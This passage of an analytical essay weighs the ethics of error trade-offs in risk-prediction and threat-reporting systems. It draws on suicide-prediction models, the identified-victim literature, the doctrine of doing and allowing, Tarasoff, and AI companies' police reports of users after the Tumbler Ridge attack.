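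Jorgensen's conditions are strict enough to rule out the most common uses of risk scores in bail decisions and street policing, though perhaps not in the pursuit of white-collar crime. They also seem to apply only to coercion, since few people object when a cancer detector takes a woman's age into account. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two crime-tracking algorithms that both spread harm unevenly between demographic groups, and argues that no prevailing theory, including predictive justice, fully explains why they seem morally different.

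### Equal because everyone is worse off

An operator can equalise error rates without helping anybody. Flagging another 131 harmless people in Eastside would raise its false positive rate to Westside's 26.3%. A detector that flags people by coin toss, or flags nobody, also has equal error rates in every group.

Some fairness toolkits can make a milder version of this mistake by adjusting predictions, or choosing a separate threshold for each group, until the gap between groups is small enough. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* warns that this can substantially reduce performance, both overall and within groups. Long's general explanation is that if the threshold already minimizes expected harm, moving it to equalize error rates must increase that harm.

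This is a decisive objection to making equal error rates the goal, but Lazar and Stone can accept it. Their principle requires better performance for the disadvantaged group, and extra false alarms in Eastside don't help Westside. The objection also doesn't apply to operators who treat a gap as a reason to look for better information. If better data raised the positive predictive value in both districts from 40% to 80%, with the same share of missed cases, the false positive rate would fall to 1.9% in Eastside and 4.4% in Westside. Westside's rate would still be more than twice as high, but the gap would shrink from nearly 15 percentage points to 2.4.

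Reich (2021), in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, recommends this approach for hiring, college admissions and lending. Reich shows that deleting demographic variables does not correct the differences in error rates. COMPAS, for example, had different error rates between groups even though it never used race.

Error rates can also matter within the harm-minimising approach. Long notes that each false positive (a needless detention) may do more damage in a community where many harmless people are already in jail. That extra harm would justify a higher threshold for detention there.

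### Who gets missed

The argument over COMPAS was mostly about false positives, because a defendant with a high score can lose his freedom. When a flag brings an offer of help, as with software that predicts suicide, people have more to fear from being missed.

In 2021 Yates Coley and colleagues published a study of nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits to seven large American health systems between 2009 and 2017. They built two statistical models to predict suicide within 90 days of a visit. They used the records of half the patients, including diagnoses, prescriptions and answers to a depression questionnaire, and tested the models on the other half. The table shows what share of the visits followed by a suicide had a score in the top tenth.

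| Patients' recorded race or ethnicity | Visits followed by suicide, per 10,000 | Caught by logistic regression | Caught by random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.65 | 62.2% | 52.8% |
| Black | 0.56 | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Not recorded | 5.71 | 27.5% | 29.3% |

In the data, only 65 visits by Black patients were followed by a suicide, so the 10% is a rough estimate. But even the top of its 95% confidence interval, 23%, is far below the figure for white patients.

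Low base rates explain part of the pattern. Reich finds that groups with lower average outcomes typically get more false negatives, and Black patients had the lowest suicide rate in the study. But patients with no recorded race had the highest rate, and the models still missed most of their suicides. American Indian and Alaska Native patients had a suicide rate close to that of white patients. Yet when comparing a visit that was followed by a suicide with one that was not, the regression model gave the first a higher score only 60% of the time for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, against 83% for white patients and the 50% expected from guessing.

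Scarce data are a likely cause, since only 21 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients were followed by a suicide. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* describes a test of existing models on mostly American Indian patients. The sample used to validate one of those models had recorded no American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Lazar and Stone would call this kind of shortfall unjust insofar as developers could have avoided it.

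A lower threshold for Black patients would catch more suicides but cause many more false alarms. NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* warns that separate thresholds could expose low-risk people in these groups to needless and intrusive interventions. If a hospital flagged half of all visits by Black patients and caught every suicide, a suicide would follow only about 1 in 9,000 of those flags, at the rate in Coley's data.

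These models are now old, and newer ones are hard to judge because data are scarce. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports that some later models caught none of the suicide attempts by Black patients, but one of the test sets included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, and another included twelve. Coley told The Hospitalist that nobody knows whether a model will help or harm until somebody evaluates it.

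### The veterans' algorithm

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a suicide-prediction model called REACH VET since 2017. McCarthy explains in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that the model scores every patient each month and flags the 0.1% at highest risk at each facility so that clinicians can review those patients' care.

*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) applied the original model to five months of records from 2018. In an average month, the model flagged about 6,300 patients, of whom 3.4 died by suicide within 30 days. Another 176 suicides occurred among patients it did not flag, a false negative rate of 98.1%. Much of this is because the model flags only one patient in 1,000 in any given month. The rate was lower for suicide attempts and deaths combined, but still 85.5%.

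Harris and colleagues also looked at veterans with recent criminal justice contact, whose suicide rate was more than twice the average. The model flagged 1.5% of them each month, against 0.1% of all patients, and nearly all of those flags were false positives for suicide. It also missed an estimated 82% of suicides among these veterans, though with so few deaths the true figure could be from 57% to 97%. Under a rule of equal false positive rates, the VA would have to flag far fewer of these veterans and offer them less help. Long makes the same point with an imaginary programme that gives money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Unequal false positives can be a burden or a benefit, depending on what a flag leads to.

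The public controversy was about women. In May 2024 The Fuller Project, a news organisation, found that the model favoured white men and treated being a white man as a stronger sign of risk than factors that mainly or only affect women (Government Executive, 2025). The VA had considered including military sexual trauma, which affects a far larger share of women than of men, but left it out (The Markup, *VA Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm to Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, 2024). The suicide rate among women veterans had risen 24% between 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the increase among men (*Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, 2025).

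Hedden could defend giving weight to being a white man if white men are at higher risk, since calibrated scores may require it. Leaving out sexual trauma is harder to defend. If it predicts suicide, the model was less accurate for women than it could have been, and the VA could have corrected this without making men's scores much worse. Men would still have lost some flags, because the programme flags a fixed share of patients and adding a woman to the list removes someone else.

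The VA replaced the model in June 2025, so the error rates that Harris and colleagues found don't describe the current one. Version 2.0 includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* says that Version 2.0 draws on 650 predictors and data from more than 7 million veterans, identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups. The laboratory's summary doesn't give new error rates by group, which are needed to judge whether the new model spreads errors more evenly.

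Equal detection rates would still not guarantee equal protection. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. McCarthy reports that the original programme reduced documented suicide attempts but had no significant effect on deaths.

Removing race may also have made the scores less fair by Hedden's standard. If two groups differ in risk and nothing else in the records reflects the difference, a model without race will give both groups the same score, too high for one and too low for the other. Hedden would rather use group membership than accept this. The VA can avoid choosing between using race and accepting inaccurate scores only if its other predictors account for the difference, which it can check by comparing scores with outcomes in each group.

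## Does it matter whether a victim can be identified?

Comparisons between groups describe errors as rates, but operators more often learn of their mistakes when a newspaper names someone the system wrongly reported or failed to protect. Schelling expected identified people to attract far more help than the same number of people known only as statistics. Experiments can show whether people favour identified victims, but not whether they should.

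### How strong the preference is

In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas, and the public sent her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein listed four ways someone like her differs from a statistical victim. We know more about her, she will certainly die without help, the accident has already happened, and she is the only person at risk, so rescuing her saves 100% of the group.

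They tested each difference separately in two questionnaire studies. In one, 127 students and shoppers judged pairs of dangers. Describing the victim did not affect their judgments, but the share of the group that would be saved did. About half thought it more important to save all 25 people who die each year at one road junction than 25 of the 50,000 who die on all American roads, and far fewer thought the opposite. People who saw the two programmes side by side were just as likely to prefer the junction, so the preference seems to have been deliberate.

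In the other study, visitors to Pittsburgh's airport read a wider range of stories. Some imagined refusing to pay for an experimental treatment for a child with lead poisoning, and others imagined refusing to fund a screening programme. Each had a 0.1% chance of saving a life, and in both stories a child then died. Those who imagined refusing the treatment felt more responsible than those who imagined refusing the screening, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The size of the group again seemed to matter, though less clearly, and adding a photograph of a victim did not make people care more.

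Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested a minimal form of identification. Students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10, and half of them lost it in a draw. Those who kept their money could share it with one of the losers, who stayed anonymous. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12.

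The same researchers then paid 234 people around Pittsburgh $5 each for a survey and handed them a letter asking for money to house a needy family. In one version the charity had already chosen the family from a list, and in the other it was about to choose. Nobody learned which family it was. People gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, described the victim much more fully. They asked some people to donate to Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and others to donate to millions of people short of food. Rokia received more. When they explained this bias beforehand, people gave less to Rokia but no more to the millions.

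More recent evidence is much less favourable. Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results in 2016 and found a small effect, which appeared only in studies with a single identified victim. Maier and colleagues later retested the Rokia study and found no effect. They also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's studies to allow for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and found almost no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, in an online atlas of replications, records the original Rokia result as having failed to replicate.

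The table gives each of these results as the difference, in standard deviations, between gifts to identified and unidentified victims. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect.

| Evidence | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein, students | 0.59 |
| Small and Loewenstein, housing charity | 0.26 |
| Lee and Feeley, studies with one identified victim | about 0.20 |
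| Lee and Feeley, all studies | about 0.10 |
| The same studies, as Maier and colleagues reanalysed them | less than 0.01 |
| Maier and colleagues' retest of the Rokia study | 0, and probably no more than 0.11 |

Two other large tests also found little effect from identifying the victim. Kogut and Ritov reported in 2005 that people offered more for one sick child with a name and a face than for an unnamed child or a group of eight. When other researchers repeated one of their experiments with 1,835 Americans, neither identification nor the number of children made a difference. *Giving (in) to help an identified person* describes two experiments with 3,671 participants, who gave no more to identified children than to unidentified ones when they knew how their choice would affect the child.

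On average, a name now seems to add little or nothing to a small donation. The retest of the Rokia study and the repeat of Kogut and Ritov's experiment both used hypothetical donations, so the effect may be larger when the money is real. A bigger limitation is that each participant reads one appeal, so the experiments hold publicity constant. News coverage can favour identified victims even if individual readers do not. Millions of people heard about Jessica McClure, while hardly any heard about the children whom preventive care could have saved.

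### Reasons to put identified people first

The bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in 1986 for the sense that we must save an identifiable person from imminent death, even when the money would do more good elsewhere. In 1990, Oregon officials drafted a list of medical treatments that conflicted with this rule. The list ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness and put capping teeth just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal, because capping cost about a hundredth as much. The officials abandoned it after an outcry.

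According to Jenni and Loewenstein, some scholars praise the impulse to favour identifiable victims as humanising, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard thought it immoral not to act when we can save identifiable lives. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued against this preference in 2009, during a debate over whether to spend limited AIDS funds in Africa on treatment or prevention. Prevention could save more people, and they argued that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved".

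Their opponents thought it unfair to abandon people who were already ill, even if prevention would save more lives. That view is compatible with believing that all lives have equal worth. But treating the sick seems fair because their need is urgent, not because anyone knows who they are. A coastguard crew, for example, will go out to a sinking ship without knowing who is aboard.

In *The normative significance of identifiability*, Żuradzki (2018) examines the other main arguments with a case adapted from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Alice and four other women are in danger. If you do nothing, Alice and one of the others will die. You can save Alice, or you can save the other victim without knowing which of the four she is.

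Norman Daniels would save Alice because the risk to her is more concentrated. Without help she is certain to die, while each of the four others has a 75% chance of surviving. (Frick reaches the same verdict by comparing each person's complaint.) Hare objects that people benefit from living, not from having a chance to live, so whichever of the four dies is hardly better off for having had good odds.

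Jenni and Loewenstein also point out that the concentration of a risk depends on which group we choose to measure. One disease might kill everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population, while another kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible. They see little sense in treating the two differently. If they are right that people favour identified victims mainly because those victims make up the whole group at risk, this objection also undermines that preference.

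Other philosophers, including John Broome, regard a chance of survival as a good to be shared fairly. Żuradzki shows that this can favour people nobody can identify. Suppose five men will die unless you act, and you can save either Anthony or one of the other four, but you can't know which one. Saving Anthony leaves the others with no chance, while the other option gives each of them a 25% chance. Someone who wants to spread chances widely should therefore let Anthony die. A lottery that saved Anthony one time in five would be fairer still, because every man would have a 20% chance.

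Hare's own argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that we should concentrate good effects and spread bad ones, other things being equal. Suppose chance would have decided which of Alice's four companions died, but you stepped in, so that it was never settled. There may then be no fact about whom you saved. You raised each woman's chance of survival from 75% to 100%, which is moderately good for four people but not very good for any one of them. Saving Alice would have been very good for Alice. The people saved by a vaccine may also be "merely statistical" in the strict sense that there is no fact about who they are, not just that we can't identify them.

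Żuradzki replies that this makes too much depend on how a danger happens to work. If pure chance determines which children Frick's risky vaccine fails, Hare's principles give us an extra reason to choose it over the partial vaccine. If an undetected gene determines this, the principles give no such reason, although doctors would see the same number of deaths and could predict them no better.

Saving Alice's companion also leaves one more woman alive, whether or not anyone can tell which of the four you saved. Hare argues for giving identified people only a modest priority, and accepts that our duty to help two statistical people is stronger than our duty to help one identified person. In practice, this makes identifiability little more than a tie-breaker.

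It is also unclear how much we have to know about someone before they count as identified. The donors in Pittsburgh gave more to a family that a charity had picked, though they knew nothing else about it. Żuradzki considers that kind of information morally meaningless, along with a surname or an identity number, especially for a public official. That seems right. A name often comes with facts that matter, such as how soon the harm would occur or how easily someone could prevent it, but those facts would matter just as much without the name.

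If identified and statistical victims should count equally, we could care less about the first or more about the second. The economist Kip Viscusi favoured reconsidering how we value statistical victims, since every victim can eventually be identified. Rokia's donors instead gave her less when they learned about the bias, although that result is also doubtful because the basic effect failed to replicate.

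### Victims nobody can predict

Some statistical victims are easier to overlook than others. Road engineers can predict fairly accurately how many people will die next year, though not who they will be. With a rare catastrophe, nobody dies in most years and a great many people die in one. In "Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones" (2017), Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that society usually does less to protect the people a catastrophe would kill, even when the average number of deaths is the same, and they saw no ethical reason for the difference. Common methods tend to underestimate low probabilities, and organisations often have an incentive to treat such risks as smaller than they are.

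Of the two safeguards described earlier, the misuse filter saved an average of ten lives a year and the age check saved three. The three lives saved by the age check would show up in the suicide figures. The filter made a very unlikely attack slightly less likely, and there is a 99.9% chance that removing it would make no difference for a century. A manager at an AI company who judged both by their records would therefore keep the age check and drop the filter. Legal liability would not correct this mistake. At $10 million a life, an attack that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, far more than the company could pay, so most of the loss would fall on other people.

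Information about who is at risk can also change the result of a cost-benefit analysis that gives no deliberate priority to anyone, as James Hammitt and Nicolas Treich showed in "Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis" (2007). Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1-in-1,000 risk of death and would each pay $10,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. If a test reveals who the victim is, the other 999 have no reason to pay. The victim cannot pay more than they own, say $500,000, so the measured benefit falls by 95%.

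An analyst who asked instead how much money the victim would accept to go without rescue might find that no sum was enough. The benefit of saving the same life would then be unlimited. The same happens with harms. A million users might each accept $1 for a 1-in-100,000 risk of a wrongful report, but the ten people who will be wrongly reported could demand far more than $1 million between them if they knew. An operator could therefore change whether its system passes by choosing to calculate the costs before or after learning who bears the errors.

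### When the rescuer does the harm

Nearly all of these arguments are about whom to rescue. A man wrongly reported to the police needed no rescue until the operator reported him, so the arguments may not apply to his case.

In the worked example, reviewers send the police 18 names, 10 of them of innocent people. The operator knows all 18 names but not which ten people it is wronging. Sympathy for identified victims may therefore not help an innocent person until somebody clears him, and until then being identified may make people harsher towards him. Small and Loewenstein, in *The Devil You Know*, found that people are more punitive towards identified wrongdoers than towards equivalent unidentified ones. Other results are mixed, according to *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, the plan for a newer experiment. Still, an operator should not assume that reviewers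 will be gentler because they can see whose messages they are reading.

The rule of rescue mostly favours the person under threat, such as the woman whose former boyfriend described waiting for her in a car park. It favours a flagged man only after he has been reported, for instance if he is in custody and the operator holds messages that would clear him. It gives no reason to set a higher threshold for reporting.

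Daniels's argument applies better here, because a risk can be concentrated on one person no matter who imposes it. But it again raises the problem of choosing a group. The ten people wrongly reported are 1 in 100,000 of the users, about 1% of those flagged, 56% of those reported and 100% of those wrongly reported. These figures all describe the same ten people, so choosing a smaller group cannot make their treatment worse. The operator can still use the percentages to judge how likely it is to be wrong at each stage, and so how carefully it should check before going further.

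Giving everyone an equal chance of being wrongly flagged is a poor way to decide whom to flag. Drawing ten users' names by lot would be the fairest way to distribute ten wrongful reports, but it would protect nobody. Fairness could be a reasonable basis for choosing between two equally accurate detectors if one kept flagging the same harmless people and the other wrongly flagged different people each time. The operator would need to know that the same people were being flagged repeatedly, but nothing else about them.

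Hare's argument holds up best after the change, and it counts against protective systems. A wrongful report is bad for a particular person, while the system often benefits everyone else only by slightly improving their odds. Self-driving cars are the clearest case. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi is a particular person, but whether a human driver would have hit somebody on the same street depends so much on accidents of timing that there may be no fact about whom the robotaxis saved. Even so, Waymo's cars injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have. Since Hare would help two merely statistical people before one identified person, a system with that record is easily justified on this view, but one that prevented only slightly more injuries than it caused might not be.

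Brock and Wikler's principle needs no adjustment. A wrongful report does the same damage whether or not a journalist ever finds the man who was reported, and an attack does the same damage whether or not anyone traces it to a missed flag. The operator harmed the wrongly flagged man, whereas it failed to help the victims of the attack. That difference may well strengthen his complaint, but it would do so even if nobody ever learned his name.

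### Thresholds that follow the news

A bias towards named victims can raise or lower a threshold. In the earlier surveillance example, there are a million harmless people and ten planners, and the operator rightly treats a missed planner as 99 times as bad as a wrongful flag. Suppose the operator gives whichever error was last in the news five times its proper weight.

| Latest news | Threshold | Cutoff | Harmless people flagged | Planners missed | Total harm, in wrongful flags |
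|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 16 matches | 69 | 1.57 | 224 |
| An attack by someone the system missed | 0.2% | 15 matches | 226 | 1.05 | 330 |
| The arrest of an innocent person | 4.8% | 17 matches | 20 | 2.21 | 239 |

The last column, which uses the correct weights, shows that the operator does worse after either story. After the story of the attack, it flags 157 more harmless people and catches only one extra planner for every two cities of this size. After the story of the arrest, it flags 49 fewer harmless people but misses about two more planners for every three cities.

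English social workers have faced pressure both for removing children wrongly and for failing to remove them. In 1987 doctors in Cleveland, in the north-east, diagnosed sexual abuse in 121 children within a few months, and the courts later sent most of them home. After the 2008 trial over the death of Peter Connelly, a toddler whom social workers had visited many times, applications to take children into care rose by about a third in a year. Some of that rise may have been a justified correction, but one death, however terrible, is very weak evidence of how many other children need to leave home.

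Operators of AI systems also respond to identifiable victims. OpenAI made its reporting criteria more flexible after Tumbler Ridge, and Detroit's police accepted stricter rules on face recognition after it led them to arrest an innocent man, Robert Williams. Jenni and Loewenstein warned that if policy depends on whether victims can be identified, advocates will publicise the identifiable people on their own side and point out that nobody knows who would benefit from the alternative.

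The direction of the bias probably depends on the kind of system. A killer whom a chatbot company failed to report makes a bigger story than a mistaken police visit, so news coverage is likely to lower the company's threshold for reporting users over time. The people in news stories about self-driving cars are mostly those the cars hit, which encourages regulators to keep the cars off the road even where they would save lives.

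Handing the decision to software would not necessarily remove the bias. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, gave 16 language models an imaginary $5 and asked how much they would donate. On average, they offered $4.06 to victims described individually and $3.79 to statistical ones, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Raiyan puts this at about twice the human effect, but appears to have mistaken Lee and Feeley's correlation of 0.10 for a difference in standard deviations. That correlation is equivalent to a difference of about 0.20 standard deviations, so the models' average bias was close to that of the people in those studies.

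The models varied widely around the average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 favoured the identified victim by 1.56 standard deviations, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 favoured the statistical victims by 0.85. Asking the models to reason step by step nearly tripled the bias, from 0.15 to 0.41, but the bias disappeared when they had to reason about lives saved per dollar. Newer models have replaced many of these, and donating imaginary money is not much like assessing threats. Even so, an operator that uses a language model to decide which cases a reviewer sees first should test it on cases with and without names.

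A named case can still show an operator that its assumptions were wrong. In the worked example, the operator expected to miss two planners in ten, so a single miss is no reason to change the threshold, even if the attack was horrific. But if the case showed that users open a new account after a ban, the operator would learn that its bans avert less harm than it had assumed, and that some of the people it bans may need a different response. It can tell these situations apart only if it wrote down the error rates it expected, and how it weighed the two errors, before the story broke.

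## Is wrongly acting worse than failing to act?

An operator that reports an innocent man to the police sets off whatever happens to him as a result, whereas an operator that misses a planned attack fails to prevent harm done by someone else. Many philosophers accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that harming people is harder to justify than failing to protect them, even if the injuries are equally bad. If the doctrine is right, an operator needs stronger evidence before reporting someone than a comparison of harms alone would require.

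Philippa Foot illustrated the doctrine with two rescues. In the first, you are driving to save five people from a rising tide, and you leave a sixth to drown elsewhere because you can't reach both places in time. In the second, one person lies trapped on the only road to the five, and you would have to run over them to get through. One person dies and five live in both cases, but most people would permit only the first rescue. On Foot's account, we do harm when we start a harmful sequence of events or keep one going, and allow harm when we fail to stop one already under way.

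James Rachels attacked the distinction in 1975 with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Jones only allowed the death, yet hardly anyone thinks he behaved better than Smith. Defenders of the distinction reply that it can matter in Foot's rescues without mattering in every case. That seems right, but it also means an operator can't excuse a missed case just by pointing out that it did nothing.

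Philosophers rarely say how much more heavily harming should count, but that weight affects the threshold for a report, as the penalty on harm did under the first view. The table uses the same formula and point values as before, with 50,000 points lost through a wrongful report and 1,000,000 gained by being saved. The first two threshold columns are for a correct report with a 50% chance of preventing the attack, and the last is for one with a 5% chance.

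| Weight on harming | Threat to one person | Threat to eight people | Threat to eight people, but reports seldom help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as allowing) | 9% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 56% |
| 100 | 91% | 56% | 93% |

Treating harm done as ten times worse than harm allowed makes a large difference, but an operator that accepts this weighting should still report a possible mass killer even when the person is much more likely to be harmless than dangerous. The last column shows that what the police can do with a report matters as much as the doctrine does.

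### Blackstone's ratio

The doctrine's closest legal parallel is Blackstone's ratio, which holds that it is better to free ten guilty people than to punish one innocent person, because a state that punishes an innocent person does the harm itself, while a state that acquits a guilty one at most allows later crimes. Blackstone's ratio requires a 91% probability of guilt to convict. Matthew Hale's ratio of five to one requires 83%, John Fortescue's twenty to one requires 95%, and Benjamin Franklin's hundred to one requires 99%.

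The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that such ratios leave out the people whom freed criminals later hurt. That omission is especially serious for a protective system, whose purpose is to prevent future harm. In the surveillance example, Blackstone's 91% would raise the cutoff from 16 matches to 21. The system would then flag almost no harmless people instead of 69, but it would miss between five and six of the ten planners instead of one or two.

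Courts don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt before an investigation. American police may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion and make an arrest on probable cause, both far weaker standards. A chatbot company's report comes before either step, so Blackstone's ratio is a poor guide to when a company should call the police, as long as the police check the report before doing anything drastic.

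The Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported spent 54 days in custody before any court had convicted him. The same message might lead to a conversation with police at the door in one country and months in jail in another, so a company that reports users worldwide shouldn't assume that *C* is the same everywhere.

### The duty to protect a stranger

The best-known legal argument on the other side comes from a murder in California. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained Poddar, but they thought him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

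Her parents sued, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person when they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient is a serious danger to that person. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

The judges started from a rule much like Foot's doctrine, that people normally have no legal duty to control what others do. They made an exception because a therapist has a special relationship with the patient. The therapists' side argued that nobody can predict violence reliably, so a duty to warn would expose many harmless patients. The majority decided that the lives warnings might save justified the risk of unnecessary warnings.

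Justice William Clark dissented, predicting that patients would stop confiding in their therapists and that more of them would become violent. The economist Griffin Edwards found some evidence for this in 2014, when he estimated that state laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. His estimate depends on comparing states that differ in many other ways, so one study cannot settle the question. The same worry applies to chatbots. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend, points out that users who fear monitoring may censor themselves, which would hide some of the people who most need help.

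The California court later limited the duty to warn in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A young offender had said that he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if he was released. Officials sent him home without warning anyone there, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened any identifiable child. Comparing complaints one at a time, as discussed above, had a similar result. It allowed an operator to report a threat against one woman but not a threat against a whole school.

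### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home, then an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI could have told the police. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes an earlier policy that already allowed OpenAI's reviewers to report a user who was an imminent threat to others.

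Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a report. The Canadian government regarded the decision as a failure and threatened to regulate chatbots, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

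O'Leary said that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for reporting accounts, so that users need not spell out a plan, and that mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, referrals to local services for people in distress, and regular checks on the thresholds its automated detectors use. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

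The policy OpenAI published in April 2026 still uses the words "imminent" and "credible", but applies them to the risk of harm rather than to planning. Investigators now rate the overall risk using structured criteria, and the detectors look for patterns across several conversations.

O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so it probably began before the attack. If the new criteria were in use by February, OpenAI could have applied them to the accounts it had banned under the old ones. Any operator that lowers its threshold has a list of past cases that fell just short of the old one, and rechecking them takes much less work than scanning everyone again.

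### Does a company that reads a warning merely allow what follows?

By Foot's definition, OpenAI probably allowed the attack rather than doing harm, since the attacker started the sequence of events and the company failed to stop it. But British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that she had used ChatGPT to plan the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI could have done harm by helping to keep the sequence going if ChatGPT supplied useful tactics, but not if it only received her fantasies and refused to assist. Outsiders can't tell which is true. The province's attorney general told Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, that the company would not hand over the conversations.

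Someone who only allows harm can still be badly at fault. If you see a child drowning in a shallow pond, you are obliged to wade in, because you would only get your clothes wet. Calling the police would have taken OpenAI very little effort too. But most of the harm from a wrong report falls on the user rather than the company, and it is much harder to demand an easy rescue when it might hurt an innocent stranger. It is still easy to demand the steps that burden nobody else, such as asking an expert to read the conversation again.

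The *Tarasoff* ruling is another reason to expect more of OpenAI than of a bystander. A chatbot company is not much like a therapist, because it has never met its users and has too many to know any one well. But the comparison became much closer after about a dozen employees had read the attacker's conversations. They had her exact words and were discussing whether she would hurt someone and who should know, as a therapist in California would have had to consider.

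A duty that begins when somebody reads the warning could encourage companies to read less. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* proposes modelling the duty on an American law that has this problem. Companies must report any child exploitation material they know about or pay fines of up to $850,000, but they don't have to search for it. OpenAI searches anyway, and made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. This is encouraging, though a company has stronger reasons to look for images that are illegal to possess than for violent talk that is usually legal.

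OpenAI also took action by banning the account. The ban stopped the attacker from using that account, but it also meant the company could no longer see what she wrote there. She opened another account, which OpenAI failed to find. When a company judges a user dangerous enough to ban but not to report, it chooses the response that best protects its own service and may leave everyone else no safer.

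Whether a report would have saved the victims is much less certain. The province claims in a court filing that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). But the police already knew the attacker. They had answered several calls about her mental health, most recently in spring 2025, and had once seized guns from the house and later returned them. American prosecutors allege that she discussed the attack with an accomplice from November 2025, five months after the ban. If officers had visited in June, they might have found little to act on, just as the campus police found little reason to hold Poddar.

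But a report could have helped later. A relative told *The Globe and Mail* that the police gave the guns back only about a month before the attack. If OpenAI's report had been on file, the police might have kept the guns. So "could have prevented" is a fair description, but nobody can say how likely prevention was.

### Reports since the attack

Chatbot companies have reported many more users since then. The table shows the best-known cases from 2026.

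| Who was reported, and by whom | Alleged threat | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Florida man, by OpenAI | To kill his former girlfriend | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Brazilian farmer, by OpenAI | To kill his son and attack police officers | 54 days in custody; denies guilt |
| Claude user, by Anthropic | To kill Anthropic's chief executive | Says he was joking; no charge by 4 September |
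| Florida woman, by Anthropic | To shoot up a sheriff's office | Felony charge; says Claude was her diary |
| South Korean man, by Anthropic | To blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Police found no danger and closed the case |

OpenAI's report on the Florida man is the easiest to defend. According to APPSO, he had checked with ChatGPT that his former girlfriend did not know about his threats, so OpenAI had a warning she lacked. He was also harassing her by phone and text. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that a deputy who read two months of his messages saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. Under the plea deal he avoided prison, and the judge withheld a formal conviction.

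The South Korean case, from late November, is the clearest false positive so far. A man in his forties, annoyed by Claude's answers, wrote that he would go to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, and send explosives by freight. Anthropic told the FBI, which told the Korean police. They went to his flat eight days after the threat, with a tactical unit standing by. He said he had been swearing in anger as a joke (김, *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, 2026). The police found no hazardous materials (New Vision, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*, 2026).

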